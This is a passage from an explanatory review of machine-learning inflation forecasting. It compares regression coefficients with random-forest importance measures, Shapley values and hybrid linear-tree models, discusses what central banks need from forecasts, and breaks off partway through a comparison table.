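Here $b_k$ is the coefficient on predictor k, and bars mark averages. Suppose expected inflation is one point above its average, last quarter's inflation three points above, and the past year's rise in the oil price 40 points above. If the other predictors are at their averages, these three contribute +1.99, −1.37 and +0.44 points, so the forecast is 1.06 points above average inflation.

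Coefficients in different units are hard to compare, but multiplying each one by its predictor's standard deviation gives the effect of a typical change in that predictor. This matters for oil, which has a coefficient of only 0.011 but whose annual price change has a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how the predictors rank in Kohlscheen's forest.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise | Rank in the forest |
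|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 1.989 | +1.77 | First |
| Lagged inflation | −0.458 | −1.47 | Second |
| Global producer prices | 0.251 | +0.91 | Fourth |
| Oil price | 0.011 | +0.43 | Third |
| Exchange rate (a rise is an appreciation) | −0.066 | −0.27 | Last in both decades |
| Output gap | 0.032 | +0.07 | Below the first four |

The two rankings are similar, so an economist who only wants a ranking doesn't need the forest.

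The regression's standard errors may be too small. If they don't allow for the overlap between neighbouring months, the correct ones could be up to √3 (about 1.7) times as large. At that upper limit, expected inflation would remain highly significant, but the t-statistic on the output gap would fall from 2.02 to 1.17, which is not significant. Allowing for shocks that hit several countries at once could reduce it further.

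### How coefficients mislead

The coefficient of −0.458 on lagged inflation means that, among quarters with the same expected inflation, oil price and other predictors, inflation tends to be lower when it was higher in the quarter before. It does not mean that high inflation in one quarter lowers inflation in the next. If forecasters expect the same inflation despite a higher past rate, that higher rate was probably a temporary jump, such as a spike in food prices that later reverses. Seasonality left in the data would also tend to make the coefficient negative.

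With no other predictors in the equation, the coefficient is −0.130. The other five predictors account for the difference of 0.328 between this and the coefficient in the full equation. For example, high inflation tends to come before quarters with high expected inflation and rising producer prices, which raise the forecast. Both coefficients are correct, but only the one from the full equation holds the other predictors fixed.

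Correlation between predictors also makes coefficients imprecise. If two predictors have a correlation of r, the standard error of each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as if they were uncorrelated. This factor is 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99.

With very many predictors, holding all but one fixed loses most of its meaning, a point Goulet Coulombe and colleagues make about a linear regression with 150 correlated variables. For example, the coefficient on manufacturing employment might describe a month in which manufacturing employment rises while total employment, hours worked and industrial production stay the same, and hardly any such months exist.

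Penalised regression makes these large equations usable for forecasting, but its coefficients are harder to interpret. Suppose three series are nearly identical and together add 0.6 points to a forecast. Ridge gives each about 0.2 or less, so all three look minor. The lasso may keep one and drop the others, so the one it keeps looks like the only driver. Both penalties also bias the coefficients towards zero, so ordinary confidence intervals no longer apply.

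The lasso's choice of which series to keep can depend heavily on chance. Suppose one predictor explains 5% of the variation in inflation, and a second has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with the first. In about 30% of samples of 216 independent months, the second predictor will look more closely related to inflation than the first.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested whether economic data support equations with only a few predictors. Their model can both drop predictors and shrink coefficients, and it measures how strongly the data support each combination of predictors. In macroeconomic, microeconomic and financial data, the support was typically spread over a wide set of models, often with many predictors, rather than concentrated on one short equation. If a lasso picks a dozen series from a large dataset, that list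 is therefore probably one of many that would have forecast inflation about as well.

### Ranking the predictors in a forest

A forest has no coefficients to report, since it may split on expected inflation thousands of times at different values. The simplest summary is split-based importance, which adds up how much each predictor's splits reduce the squared error across all the trees. In the six-quarter economy from the first section, the total squared error is 2.23 before the tree splits on the output gap and 0.145 afterwards, so that split adds 2.08 to the output gap's importance.

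In Kohlscheen's forest, expected inflation ranks first among the predictors of current-quarter inflation, closely followed by lagged inflation. For inflation 12 months ahead, expected inflation stays first and global producer prices move up to second. For core inflation, which leaves out energy, the oil price drops below the output gap.

A ranking like this is easy to misread because it gives a predictor the same credit whether it raises forecasts or lowers them. Kohlscheen describes lagged inflation as capturing inertia in price setting. Inertia would mean that high inflation tends to follow high inflation, but lagged inflation has a negative coefficient in both of his regressions. The forest may have found a positive link under some conditions, but the ranking can't show whether it did.

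Split-based importance also uses the training data, where even a useless predictor reduces the error at some splits by chance. A predictor with more distinct values offers more places to split, and so more chances to fit noise. Lagged inflation can differ in every country and month, while the oil price has at most about 258 values, one for each month of the panel. This may favour lagged inflation, although the exchange rate also differs by country and still ranks last. The oil price may benefit for a different reason: it helps a tree to identify the date, so it can get credit for anything else that happened in the same month.

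Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions become when the economist shuffles one predictor's values across observations. It works for any model. In a linear regression, shuffling predictor k raises the mean squared error on the training data by

$$2\,b_k^2\,\sigma_k^2$$

on average, where $\sigma_k$ is the predictor's standard deviation. In Kohlscheen's regression, shuffling expected inflation would raise the RMSE by 41%, and shuffling lagged inflation would raise it by 30%.

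Judging by the t-statistic on expected inflation, dropping that predictor and refitting the regression would raise the RMSE by only about 17%, because the other predictors would partly replace it. Permutation importance measures how much a fitted model relies on a predictor, so it can far exceed the increase in error from refitting the model without that predictor.

Shuffling also breaks the order of a time series, as García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, a survey of explanation methods. A shuffled observation might combine the oil price of 2008 with the expected inflation of 2015. The model was never fitted to such a combination, so we can learn little about its real forecasts from its error there.

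### The shape of a relationship

Partial dependence shows how a forest's prediction changes with one predictor. The economist sets that predictor to a chosen value in every observation, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Kohlscheen uses a simpler version, varying one predictor while holding the others at their means.

The forest predicts inflation of 1.85% when expected inflation is 2%, and 1.10 points more when expected inflation is 4%. The pooled regression, fitted to the same data, gives a difference of 3.98 points. An economist would conclude from the regression that a rise in expected inflation goes with a rise in actual inflation about twice as large, but from the forest that the link weakens once expectations are high.

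Some of this flattening may come from the random forest method. An expected rate of 4% is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the forest has few similar observations and must average them with more typical ones.

Kohlscheen also fitted separate forests to each decade. The average slope on expected inflation fell from 1.37 in 2000–2010 to 0.75 in the following decade, when the curve flattened at a lower level of expectations. The oil price became more important. He concludes that expectations have become somewhat less important.

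A forest could produce a similar drop even if the true relationship never changed, because it shrinks weak signals more than strong ones. Suppose the true slope is 1.5 in both decades, and the forest's estimate in the first decade is 80% of that, or 1.2. If the standard deviation of expected inflation halves in the second decade, the variance of the signal falls by three quarters. With the same noise, the shrinkage formula for linear slopes given earlier then leaves only 50% of the true slope, or 0.75. Kohlscheen reports the spread of expectations only for the whole period and gives no standard errors for the slopes, so his results don't rule this out.

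The two models differ most on the output gap. In the regression, a fall in the gap from 0 to −4 lowers predicted inflation by only 0.13 points, so economic slack seems to matter little. In the forest, the link between the gap and inflation appears mainly when the gap is below −1, so the regression's small coefficient may be an average of a strong link in slumps and almost none in booms.

Kohlscheen adds that the weak link in booms seems to suggest that supply disruptions, rather than excess demand, caused the surge in inflation after 2021. The forest is weak evidence for this because his data end in mid-2021, and a tree groups any stronger boom with the strongest ones in its data. The evidence on slumps is also limited, because deep slumps tend to hit many countries at once, as in 2009 and 2020, and so give few independent examples.

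When predictors are correlated, partial dependence also relies on unrealistic combinations of their values. For example, countries where forecasters expect 4% inflation rarely had average inflation in the previous quarter, but the curve includes predictions for that combination. Accumulated local effects, which García-García and colleagues recommend for correlated predictors, use more realistic combinations. The economist takes the observations with expected inflation between, say, 1.9% and 2.1%, changes expected inflation in each from 1.9% to 2.1%, and averages the changes in the prediction. She repeats this for every other range and adds up the average changes to draw the curve.

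### Dividing a forecast among the predictors

Shapley values split a single forecast into contributions from each predictor, as a linear regression does automatically. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Here the players are the predictors, and the payoff is the difference between the forecast and a baseline.

Suppose the baseline forecast is 2.0%. Knowing only that the oil price is high raises it to 2.4%, knowing only that expected inflation is high raises it to 2.6%, and knowing both raises it to 3.6%. The contribution of each predictor depends on which one comes first:

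| Order | Oil price adds | Expected inflation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price first | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Expected inflation first | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The Shapley values of 0.7 and 0.9 add up to the full 1.6 points. With K predictors, the general formula is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\not\ni k}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big]$$

where S is any set of predictors that leaves out k, |S| is the number of predictors in it, and v(S) is the forecast when the model knows only those predictors. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the predictors in S come before k. Six predictors have only 64 possible sets, but the number of sets for the 532 Dutch predictors has 161 digits. An efficient algorithm can still calculate exact values for trees, while many other models need approximations.

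Shapley values do not show interactions between variables separately. In the example, oil alone adds 0.4 points and expected inflation alone adds 0.6. The remaining 0.6 points come from their combination, which Shapley values split equally between them. A model with no interaction, in which oil always adds 0.7 points and expected inflation always adds 0.9, would have the same Shapley values for this forecast. But if the oil price fell back to normal, the first model's forecast would drop by 1.0 point and the second's by 0.7. Extensions of Shapley values report interactions separately.

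The values also depend on what "knowing only the oil price" means. Some versions fill in the missing predictors with values from other observations, regardless of the oil price in those observations. In these versions, the Shapley values of a linear regression are exactly $b_k(x_k-\bar x_k)$, the contributions in the first formula.

Other versions fill in values that are typical when the oil price is high. Suppose a model uses only expected inflation and forecasts 3.0%, against a baseline of 2.0%. If high oil prices usually come with high expected inflation, knowing the oil price alone might raise the forecast to 2.6%. Oil adds 0.6 points if it is considered first and 0 if it is considered after expected inflation, so it gets the average, 0.3 points, even though the model doesn't use it.

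Economists can plot a predictor's Shapley values against its level to see how a model's predictions vary with that predictor. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) does this for Canada, using boosted trees with past inflation, past unemployment and the calendar month as predictors. Past inflation mattered most. Predicted inflation fell only slightly as unemployment rose from 5% to 8%, but steeply once unemployment passed about 10%.

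Agyekum notes that research on the United States usually finds the Phillips curve steeper when unemployment is low. The steep part of the Canadian curve comes from the pandemic months of 2020, when lockdowns and low oil prices also held inflation down. The model includes neither as a predictor, so its estimated effect of unemployment may include theirs. The curve's shape resembles Kohlscheen's result for the output gap, but his data include the same months, so the two studies are not independent evidence that slack matters mainly in deep slumps.

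Shapley values can also show how much each predictor contributes to a gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues used them to find which features of British shop prices improved their forecasts after 2020. The gains came from the middle and tails of the distribution of price changes, and from indicators for the calendar month. The share of prices that changed contributed essentially nothing.

### Testing the explanations

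A Shapley value shows how a predictor moved the forecast, even if the forecast was wrong. Buckmann and Joseph (2022), in *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, propose a way to check whether the predictor moved it in the right direction. Their workflow has three steps:

1. Compare the accuracy of the machine-learning models with that of simpler ones.
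2. Calculate Shapley values and compare them across models.
3. Regress the actual outcomes on the Shapley values.

The third step, which Joseph developed in *From interpretability to inference* (2019), uses the equation

$$y_t=\phi_0+\sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\phi_k(x_t)$ is the contribution of predictor k to the forecast for date t. If $\beta_k$ is 1, outcomes moved one for one with that contribution. A value above 1 means that the model understated the predictor's contribution, and a value near zero means that the contribution had little to do with the outcome. The test is one-sided. A Shapley value already includes the sign of the contribution, so only a positive $\beta_k$ supports the model.

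Buckmann and Joseph applied this to US unemployment rather than inflation. They made 359 monthly forecasts of its change over a year, covering 1990 to 2019, using ten predictors from FRED-MD. For boosted trees, $\beta_k$ was 1.13 for industrial production and 0.94 for the stock market, both highly significant. For the oil price it was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.387. The trees used the oil price to adjust their forecasts, but there is no clear evidence that the adjustments helped.

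The results list each predictor's average share of the contributions, with a plus or minus sign for its overall direction and stars for significance. Industrial production gets −0.217 with three stars. It accounts for about 22% of the contributions, and higher production goes with lower unemployment a year later. The format resembles a regression table, but −0.217 isn't the effect of a one-unit change, because in a forest that effect varies with conditions.

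The significance tests have limits too. $\beta_k$ does not measure the direction or size of a predictor's effect, since even a tiny contribution can match outcomes one for one. The results apply only to the range of conditions in the test data. Each outcome covers 12 months, so the outcomes overlap, and the 359 forecasts contain only about 30 separate years. P-values that don't allow for this overlap would be too small.

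The choice of importance measure can also change how predictors rank. In Buckmann and Joseph's random forest, the three-month Treasury bill rate ranked higher by permutation importance than by Shapley values. Permutation importance measures a predictor's effect on accuracy, while Shapley values measure its effect on the forecast, whether or not the forecast is accurate. When Buckmann and Joseph shuffled the predictors but measured the change in the forecast instead of the change in error, the ranking moved closer to the Shapley ranking.

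An economist can also check whether different models show similar relationships between the predictors and the forecast. With ten predictors, four machine-learning methods produced relationships of similar shape. For example, large stock-market falls went with much higher predicted unemployment, while large rises lowered it only slightly. With 97 predictors, the shapes no longer matched well, and the ten most important predictors accounted for only 41% of the variation in the forest's predictions. Having many predictors therefore makes a forest hard to interpret for much the same reason as a regression.

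### Explaining a forecast by past episodes

An economist can also explain a forest's forecast by the past dates it draws on. Each date contributes its outcome times its weight. If the 3.6% forecast in the oil example puts 25% of its weight on 1973–1980, when inflation averaged 9%, and 75% on later years, when it averaged 1.8%, the earlier period contributes 2.25 percentage points and the later years 1.35. Both explanations account for the whole forecast exactly, but the Shapley values attribute its high level to oil and expected inflation, while the weights attribute it to a resemblance to the 1970s.

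Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that dates are easier to interpret than predictors when there are far fewer dates. Their inflation models have 1,732 predictors but 235 quarters of training data, from 1961 to 2019. Economists also know a good deal about what happened in many of those quarters.

Their clearest example is the third quarter of 2020, when inflation was 4.5% at an annual rate but every model forecast less, some as little as −5%. The models had put a disproportionate weight on the Great Recession, especially the fourth quarter of 2008, when oil prices also fell sharply. Some also treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, which lowered their forecasts further. Removing these inferences brought the forecasts much closer to actual inflation. A random forest can't treat one period as the opposite of another, because its weights are never negative.

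An economist who saw these weights in 2020 could have asked whether a financial crisis was a good guide to an economy reopening after lockdowns. That question would have been less obvious from a list of coefficients.

In early 2021, ridge regression, boosted trees and a neural network relied on the years before the pandemic and forecast inflation just above 2%. Kernel ridge regression gave much more weight to 1974–1986. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that by mid-2021 this information would have given an analyst quantitative support for expecting high inflation to return.

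However, the analyst would also have found support for the opposite view, and could not have told from the weights which model was right. Even the model that drew on 1974–1986 was only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark. From 2021 to early 2024, its error in forecasting one quarter ahead was 3% lower than that of an AR model with four lags, while the forest's was 4% higher.

The weights also don't show which predictors made two dates look similar. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues leave confidence bands for the weights to future work, so for now an economist can't easily tell whether two dates would still look similar if the data were slightly different.

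### Why a good predictor may not be a cause

Suppose a shock would raise inflation by s percentage points if the central bank did nothing. The bank sees it coming and raises its interest rate by s points, and each point of that increase lowers inflation by half a point. Inflation then rises by s − 0.5s, or 0.5s. Because inflation rises half a point for every point the rate rises, a regression of inflation on the interest rate gives a coefficient of +0.5, although the true effect of the rate is −0.5.

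A forest grown on the same data would also predict higher inflation when interest rates are higher. Both models would forecast well as long as the central bank behaved as before. If the bank raised rates by two points without a shock, both would predict a one-point rise in inflation, but inflation would fall by one point. More data from the same period would not correct the error, and neither would a Shapley value, which would accurately show that the interest rate raised the forecast.

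Badrawani (2025), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data*, raises this problem for Indonesia. If policymakers raise interest rates because they expect inflation, prices may still rise afterwards, but by less than they would have without the higher rates.

Expected inflation is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Kohlscheen argues that its importance in his forest strengthens the case for inflation targeting, in which the central bank commits to a target partly to keep expectations steady. But his measure comes from a survey of forecasters, mostly at banks, who don't set the prices in the index. If a government announces a sales tax increase, the forecasters raise their forecasts, and inflation then rises. Their forecasts predict inflation well, but persuading them to expect lower inflation wouldn't stop the tax from raising prices.

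For the current quarter, inflation can also affect expectations, because forecasters may raise them after seeing prices rise. Expectations may affect inflation through wages and pricing decisions, but neither the coefficient of 1.989 nor their first-place ranking in the forest measures that effect. Kohlscheen calls the forest's partial effects only suggestive, because they describe the data and don't rest on a structured econometric theory.

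Causal Shapley values are meant to address this problem. García-García and colleagues explain that these values are based on what would happen if someone set the interest rate high, rather than on what usually happens when it is high. To calculate them, the economist needs a diagram of which variables affect which others, and if the diagram is wrong, the Shapley values will be wrong too.

Without such a diagram, she needs changes in a predictor that are unrelated to the other causes of inflation. In the central-bank example, suppose the economist can measure the shock and the bank sometimes moves its rate at random. A regression of inflation on the shock and the interest rate then gives their correct effects, +1 and −0.5. With enough data, a forest given the same two variables would also predict lower inflation at higher interest rates for any given shock.

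## Can one model be both flexible and readable?

A model can be both flexible and readable to a degree. Several recent models keep a linear equation, or a few labelled components, and use trees or a neural network to capture thresholds and interactions. Before the pandemic, some of them forecast US inflation more accurately than an autoregression with fixed coefficients. There is less evidence since 2020, and it is less favourable. The parts an economist can read are also harder to interpret than they look.

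### A linear equation with coefficients from a forest

Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, proposed a model that keeps a short linear equation but lets its coefficients change over time:

$$y_t=X_t\beta_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \beta_t=\mathcal F(S_t)$$

Here $X_t$ contains the few predictors in the equation, such as recent inflation. $S_t$ is a much larger set that can include hundreds of economic series and the date. The forest $\mathcal F$ uses $S_t$ to set the coefficients for each period. An ordinary random forest is the special case in which $X_t$ contains only a constant.

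Each leaf of a tree now holds a small regression instead of an average. To choose a split, the algorithm tries predictors j and thresholds c, fits a regression on each side, and keeps the split that minimises

$$\min_{\beta_1}\Big[\sum_{S_{j,t}\le c}(y_t-X_t\beta_1)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2\Big]+\min_{\beta_2}\Big[\sum_{S_{j,t}>c}(y_t-X_t\beta_2)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2\Big]$$

The λ terms are ridge penalties, which keep the regressions stable when a leaf has few observations. The forest then averages the coefficients over its trees. Suppose one tree puts the current quarter in a leaf with the equation 1.0 + 0.6 × past inflation, and another puts it in a leaf with 2.0 + 0.2 × past inflation. The averaged equation is 1.5 + 0.4 × past inflation, so past inflation of 5% gives a forecast of 3.5%.

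The linear part reduces the amount of data the model needs. Suppose past inflation is spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and the true forecast rises by 0.8 points for each point of past inflation. A regression can describe this with one slope. A single tree that approximates the line with four equal steps has an RMSE of 0.58 points from the approximation alone. Sixteen steps reduce this to 0.14, but they require 15 splits and leave each leaf with only a sixteenth of the data.

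Goulet Coulombe's simulations show the same problem. When the artificial data came from a fixed autoregression, an ordinary forest did poorly even with twice as much data. The AR model was the most accurate, and the new model came much closer to it than the ordinary forest did. But when he replaced past values in the linear part with random noise, the new model did no better than an ordinary forest, so its advantage depends on a sensible linear equation.

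*Local Linear Forests* (Friedberg et al., 2018) had already combined forests with linear regression. The method uses the weights that a forest gives to past observations to fit a regression instead of taking an average. In the six-quarter economy from the first section, the two-tree forest predicts inflation of 2.02% at an output gap of 4. A regression with the same weights, without a penalty, has a slope of only 0.03 there and predicts 2.11%, slightly above the highest rate in the data. The ordinary regression line has a slope of 0.31 and predicts 3.0%.

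Local linear forests use the same predictors for the splits and the regressions. Goulet Coulombe uses different predictors for each, because a regression on hundreds of economic series in every leaf would be neither feasible nor readable. To make the coefficients change more smoothly over time, he also includes data from the two periods before and after each observation in a leaf's regression, at a lower weight. The spread of a coefficient across trees gives an uncertainty band, which most summaries of an ordinary forest lack.

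### A Phillips curve that comes and goes

To study the Phillips curve, Goulet Coulombe fitted this equation to quarterly US data up to the end of 2019:

$$\pi_t=\alpha_t+\phi_t\,r_t+\gamma_t\,g_t+\delta_t\,m_t+\varepsilon_t$$

The predictors are average inflation over the past four quarters ($r_t$), the unemployment gap ($g_t$, positive when unemployment is below its trend) and import-price inflation ($m_t$). An economist can plot each coefficient over time and read it much like one from an ordinary regression.

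The coefficient on the unemployment gap, $\gamma_t$, has fallen since the 1980s, both in the forest and in a standard model with slowly drifting coefficients. The forest's estimates also swing widely over the business cycle. They peaked before the first three recessions in the sample and fell close to zero after every recession since 1960. They have a correlation of 0.81 with capacity utilisation, which measures how fully firms use their plant and equipment. On this reading, a tight labour market raises inflation noticeably, while slack lowers it only a little.

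The weight on recent inflation, $\phi_t$, also varies with the business cycle, usually falling by about 0.25 in a recession and staying lower for some quarters afterwards. Goulet Coulombe suggests that a sudden downturn makes the past year's inflation a poor guide to the next quarter, so the long-run level becomes more useful.

These paths show patterns that a single coefficient would average out. They may also help explain why Atkeson and Ohanian's Phillips-curve forecasts did so badly. In a monthly version of the model, the link between economic activity and inflation was very weak throughout the 1990s, which made up most of their test period.

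### Large gains from 2003 to 2014

Goulet Coulombe tested the monthly models on US inflation from 2003 to 2014, using FRED-MD. The target was average inflation over the forecast horizon. The best versions had errors up to 33% lower than the AR model's at 12 months and 45% lower at 24 months. At 24 months, even the weakest version's error was 27% lower than the AR model's, compared with 16% lower for the best model of any other kind. The weakest version's error was about 13% below that model's.

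These gains are much larger than most in this literature, but the test covers only twelve years, or six non-overlapping two-year periods. The AR benchmark is also weak at this horizon. Its fixed coefficients are estimated on data going back to the early 1960s, so its long forecasts tend to return to an average that includes the high inflation of the 1970s.

Comparisons within the study are better evidence that changing coefficients help. One version added summaries of economic activity and leading indicators to an autoregression. With fixed coefficients, this equation forecast monthly inflation very badly, but with coefficients from a forest it was often close to the best model. Another model fitted a fixed autoregression first and then grew a forest on its residuals. It did well for several other series but not for inflation, so letting the autoregressive part change seems to matter.

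The quarterly results are less favourable to the new model. An ordinary forest was the most accurate model for inflation, with errors 12% to 15% below the AR model's at all horizons. It had extra predictors that condense each series' recent history into two averages. The autoregressive version of the new model came close behind. Goulet Coulombe uses the coefficients to explain that quarterly inflation depended very little on its own recent values during the test period, so the new model's linear part could add almost nothing.

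### What a changing coefficient can hide

The data may not determine a coefficient path well, even though the path looks like a history of how the economy worked. The intercept also changes over time and can absorb part of a predictor's effect. Suppose the unemployment gap is close to −3 in every quarter in a leaf. An intercept of 2.0 with a slope of 0.2 predicts inflation of 1.4%, and so does an intercept of 1.4 with a slope of zero. The ridge penalty would then largely determine which pair the model reports. A slope near zero after recessions could therefore mean that the gap has little effect on inflation, or that it varies too little in those quarters for the model to measure the effect.

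The coefficients also change when the model gets new data. Goulet Coulombe fitted the Phillips curve to data up to 1995 and used the forest to project the coefficient on the unemployment gap from later economic conditions. The projected coefficient rose before 2000 and 2008 to levels like those of the 1970s, far above later estimates. A version fitted up to 2007 correctly projected a decline after the financial crisis, but not to zero. The forest therefore predicted the timing of the swings fairly well but not their size. An economist using the 1995 version in 2007 would have greatly overestimated the inflation risk from a tight labour market.

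Kohlscheen found a link between slack and inflation mainly in slumps, whereas Goulet Coulombe, using another forest, found it in booms and hardly at all after recessions. The samples may explain the difference, since Goulet Coulombe's includes the inflationary booms of the 1960s and 1970s, while Kohlscheen's starts in 2000. Both models could fit either shape, so flexibility alone doesn't show whether the Phillips curve is steeper in booms or slumps.

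Accurate forecasts don't confirm the story either. At the longer monthly horizons, the most accurate version could split only on past inflation and the date, and had no information about housing or capacity utilisation. Its success suggests that much of the accuracy came from slow changes in the level and persistence of inflation, rather than from the business-cycle swings that make the Phillips-curve plot interesting.

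Even a well-estimated coefficient path can have several explanations. In the monthly model, the activity coefficient is high mainly when housing is booming. Goulet Coulombe suggests that building permits may signal future economic activity, or that housing costs may respond more to the business cycle than other prices do. A central bank might respond differently to each explanation, but it can't tell from the coefficient which one applies.

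The cyclical pattern in the unemployment coefficient became clearer when he added controls for supply shocks and monetary policy, which supports the paths, although the coefficient was smaller overall. The plots are most useful for finding hypotheses to test with other data, and are weaker evidence about the size of an effect at a particular date.

### Adding straight lines to boosted trees

Goulet Coulombe's LGB+, from May 2026, doesn't require the economist to choose a linear equation in advance. It starts from average inflation and at each step prepares two possible corrections to its remaining errors:

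1. Fit a small tree to the errors.
2. From a random subset of predictors, find the one most correlated with the errors and fit a straight line to it.
3. Compare the two corrections on observations left out of that step, and add a fraction of the better one to the forecast.

A simpler variant skips the competition and adds one linear correction after every block of trees. In both versions, the forecast is average inflation plus all the linear and tree corrections.

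An economist can add up the linear corrections for each predictor and read the total as an ordinary coefficient, and can also see how much of a given forecast came from the trees. The table gives RMSEs for forecasts of US inflation from 2007 to 2019, each divided by the RMSE of an AR model with four lags.

| Model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
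| LGB+, competing corrections | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LGB+, alternating corrections | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The linear corrections reduced the error of boosted trees by 13% to 15% one quarter ahead and by 6% to 10% two quarters ahead. They did not help at four quarters, where the competing version was slightly worse. This fits the idea that inflation's relationship with its recent past is close to linear and matters most at short horizons. However, none of the LGB+ models' gains over the AR model was statistically significant, and after 2020 neither version beat the AR model at any horizon.

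The two parts add up exactly to the forecast, but Goulet Coulombe cautions that the tree part may contain some linear relationships, because several small steps can approximate a line. The linear part's corrections closely resemble a lasso, so its choice among similar predictors is as fragile as a lasso's.

The split can still help diagnose a failure. In the forecasts of housing starts, building permits were the most useful predictor before the pandemic, mainly through the linear part, but afterwards they made the forecasts worse. An economist who saw this could stop relying on permits without discarding the whole model.

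### Components with economic labels

Another approach is to group the predictors by economic role. In *Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (2025), a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger build boosted trees around the components of a Phillips curve. The algorithm updates one group of predictors at a time, so the forecast is a sum of labelled contributions:

$$\hat y=\bar y+\sum_b f_b(x_b)$$

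Each group b might represent expected inflation, slack or supply costs. The trees can make the forecast respond non-linearly to slack, while the economist still sees one figure for how much slack added to the forecast. Goulet Coulombe points out that, unlike LGB+, the model consists entirely of trees and doesn't separate linear from non-linear effects.

The model also restricts the direction of some effects. For example, it might require that more slack never raises predicted inflation. The algorithm would then have to reject or adjust a split that forecasts 2.4% inflation on the high-slack side and 2.1% on the low-slack side. This prevents a few odd quarters from producing an implausible curve, which is valuable in a short sample. But the data then determine only the size and shape of a restricted effect. Its direction is an assumption, so an economist can't cite it as evidence for the Phillips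 curve.

If every tree uses predictors from only one group, the model can't capture interactions between groups, such as oil prices having a larger effect when the economy is near capacity. The labels also depend on the economist's choices. A rise in oil prices can raise expected inflation, and the model may assign the effect to either group.

Goulet Coulombe also reports results for a neural network with a similar layout, which has separate parts for expected inflation, the output gap and commodity prices. The table compares it with an ordinary neural network, with both again measured relative to the AR model.

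| Period | Network | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2007–2019 | With Phillips-curve parts | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 2021–early 2025 | Ordinary | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| 2021–early 2025 | With Phillips-curve parts | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

The network with labelled parts was more accurate in four of the six comparisons, so imposing an economic structure didn't generally reduce accuracy in this test. After 2020, the network remained slightly more accurate than the AR model at one and two quarters ahead, but was much less accurate at four. The later period has only 17 quarters, and none of the differences between the network and the AR model was significant in either period.

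### More accuracy, but no easier to read

Some researchers have improved flexible models without trying to make them readable. A foundation model, for example, learns general patterns from many datasets before it is applied to economic data. Goulet Coulombe tested one called TabPFN, which its developers trained on artificial tables. TabPFN's errors for inflation ranged from 5% below to 12% above the AR model's before the pandemic, and from 8% below to 16% above afterwards. It has no coefficients or labelled components, so an economist who chose it over the AR model in this test would have given up readability for little or no gain in accuracy.

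Beck and Wolf's hedged random forest has better results. It grows an ordinary forest but replaces the equal weights on the trees with weights w that minimise the estimated squared error:

$$\min_w\;(w'\hat\mu)^2+w'\hat\Sigma w\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j w_j=1,\;\; \sum_j |w_j|\le 2$$

The vector $\hat\mu$ contains each tree's average error, and $\hat\Sigma$ measures how much the errors vary and move together. The first term penalises a combined forecast that is too high or too low on average, and the second penalises one whose errors vary widely. A tree can get a negative weight if subtracting part of its forecast cancels errors that the other trees share. The last condition prevents extreme weights by keeping the sum of the negative weights at or above −0.5.

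Beck and Wolf estimate both inputs from the trees' errors on the training data, giving more weight to recent months. Each month gets 15% less weight than the month after it, so the latest 12 months account for about 86% of the total. Favoring recent months produced most of the improvement. When they weighted all months equally, the average change in error across horizons ranged from a 1% reduction to a 3% increase, depending on the inflation measure.

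They tested the model on four US and two Swiss inflation measures from 1990 to March 2025, at horizons of 1 to 12 months. Its average RMSE was 3.2% to 8.2% lower than an ordinary forest's, with the largest gain for Swiss core inflation. The improvement was significant at the 10% level in 61 of the 72 combinations of measure and horizon.

The new weights make the forest harder to read. A weight on one of 500 trees has no economic meaning. An ordinary forest's forecast is an average of past inflation rates with positive weights, but subtracting trees can give some past dates a negative weight. In the forecasts of US headline inflation, the negative tree weights typically added up to about −0.25. If the trees with positive weights predict 6% on average and the others predict 2%, the forecast is 1.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 2, or 7%. Negative weights can therefore take the forecast above the highest rate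 in the training data.

The hedged forest's lead grew through most of the 35 years, and fastest after recessions. But Beck and Wolf's main results compare it only with an ordinary forest, not with ridge or an AR model. Reweighting reduced errors for US headline inflation by 3.4% on average. If it reduced the ordinary forest's post-2020 errors in Goulet Coulombe's test by the same percentage, they would still be 12% to 18% higher than the AR model's.

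## How much does a loss of transparency matter to central banks and the public?

A loss of transparency matters little when a central bank only needs a forecast, but much more when it has to choose between policies or explain a mistake. The central banks that use random forests use them alongside linear equations, structural models and staff judgement. In most tests, the forest's gain over a good linear model is too small to justify giving up those other methods.

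### What is the forecast for?

A central bank uses inflation forecasts in at least four ways. It predicts inflation under current policy, explains the prediction to the committee that sets interest rates, studies "what if" scenarios, and accounts for its errors afterwards.

Regressions and forests are reduced-form models, which describe how inflation has moved with other variables but not why. A structural model describes how households, firms and the central bank make decisions. The main structural model at central banks is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which firms set prices partly according to what they expect the central bank to do.

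| Use | Short regression | Random forest | Structural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict inflation under current policy | Yes, and often hard to beat | Yes, sometimes slightly better | Yes, often with staff judgement added |
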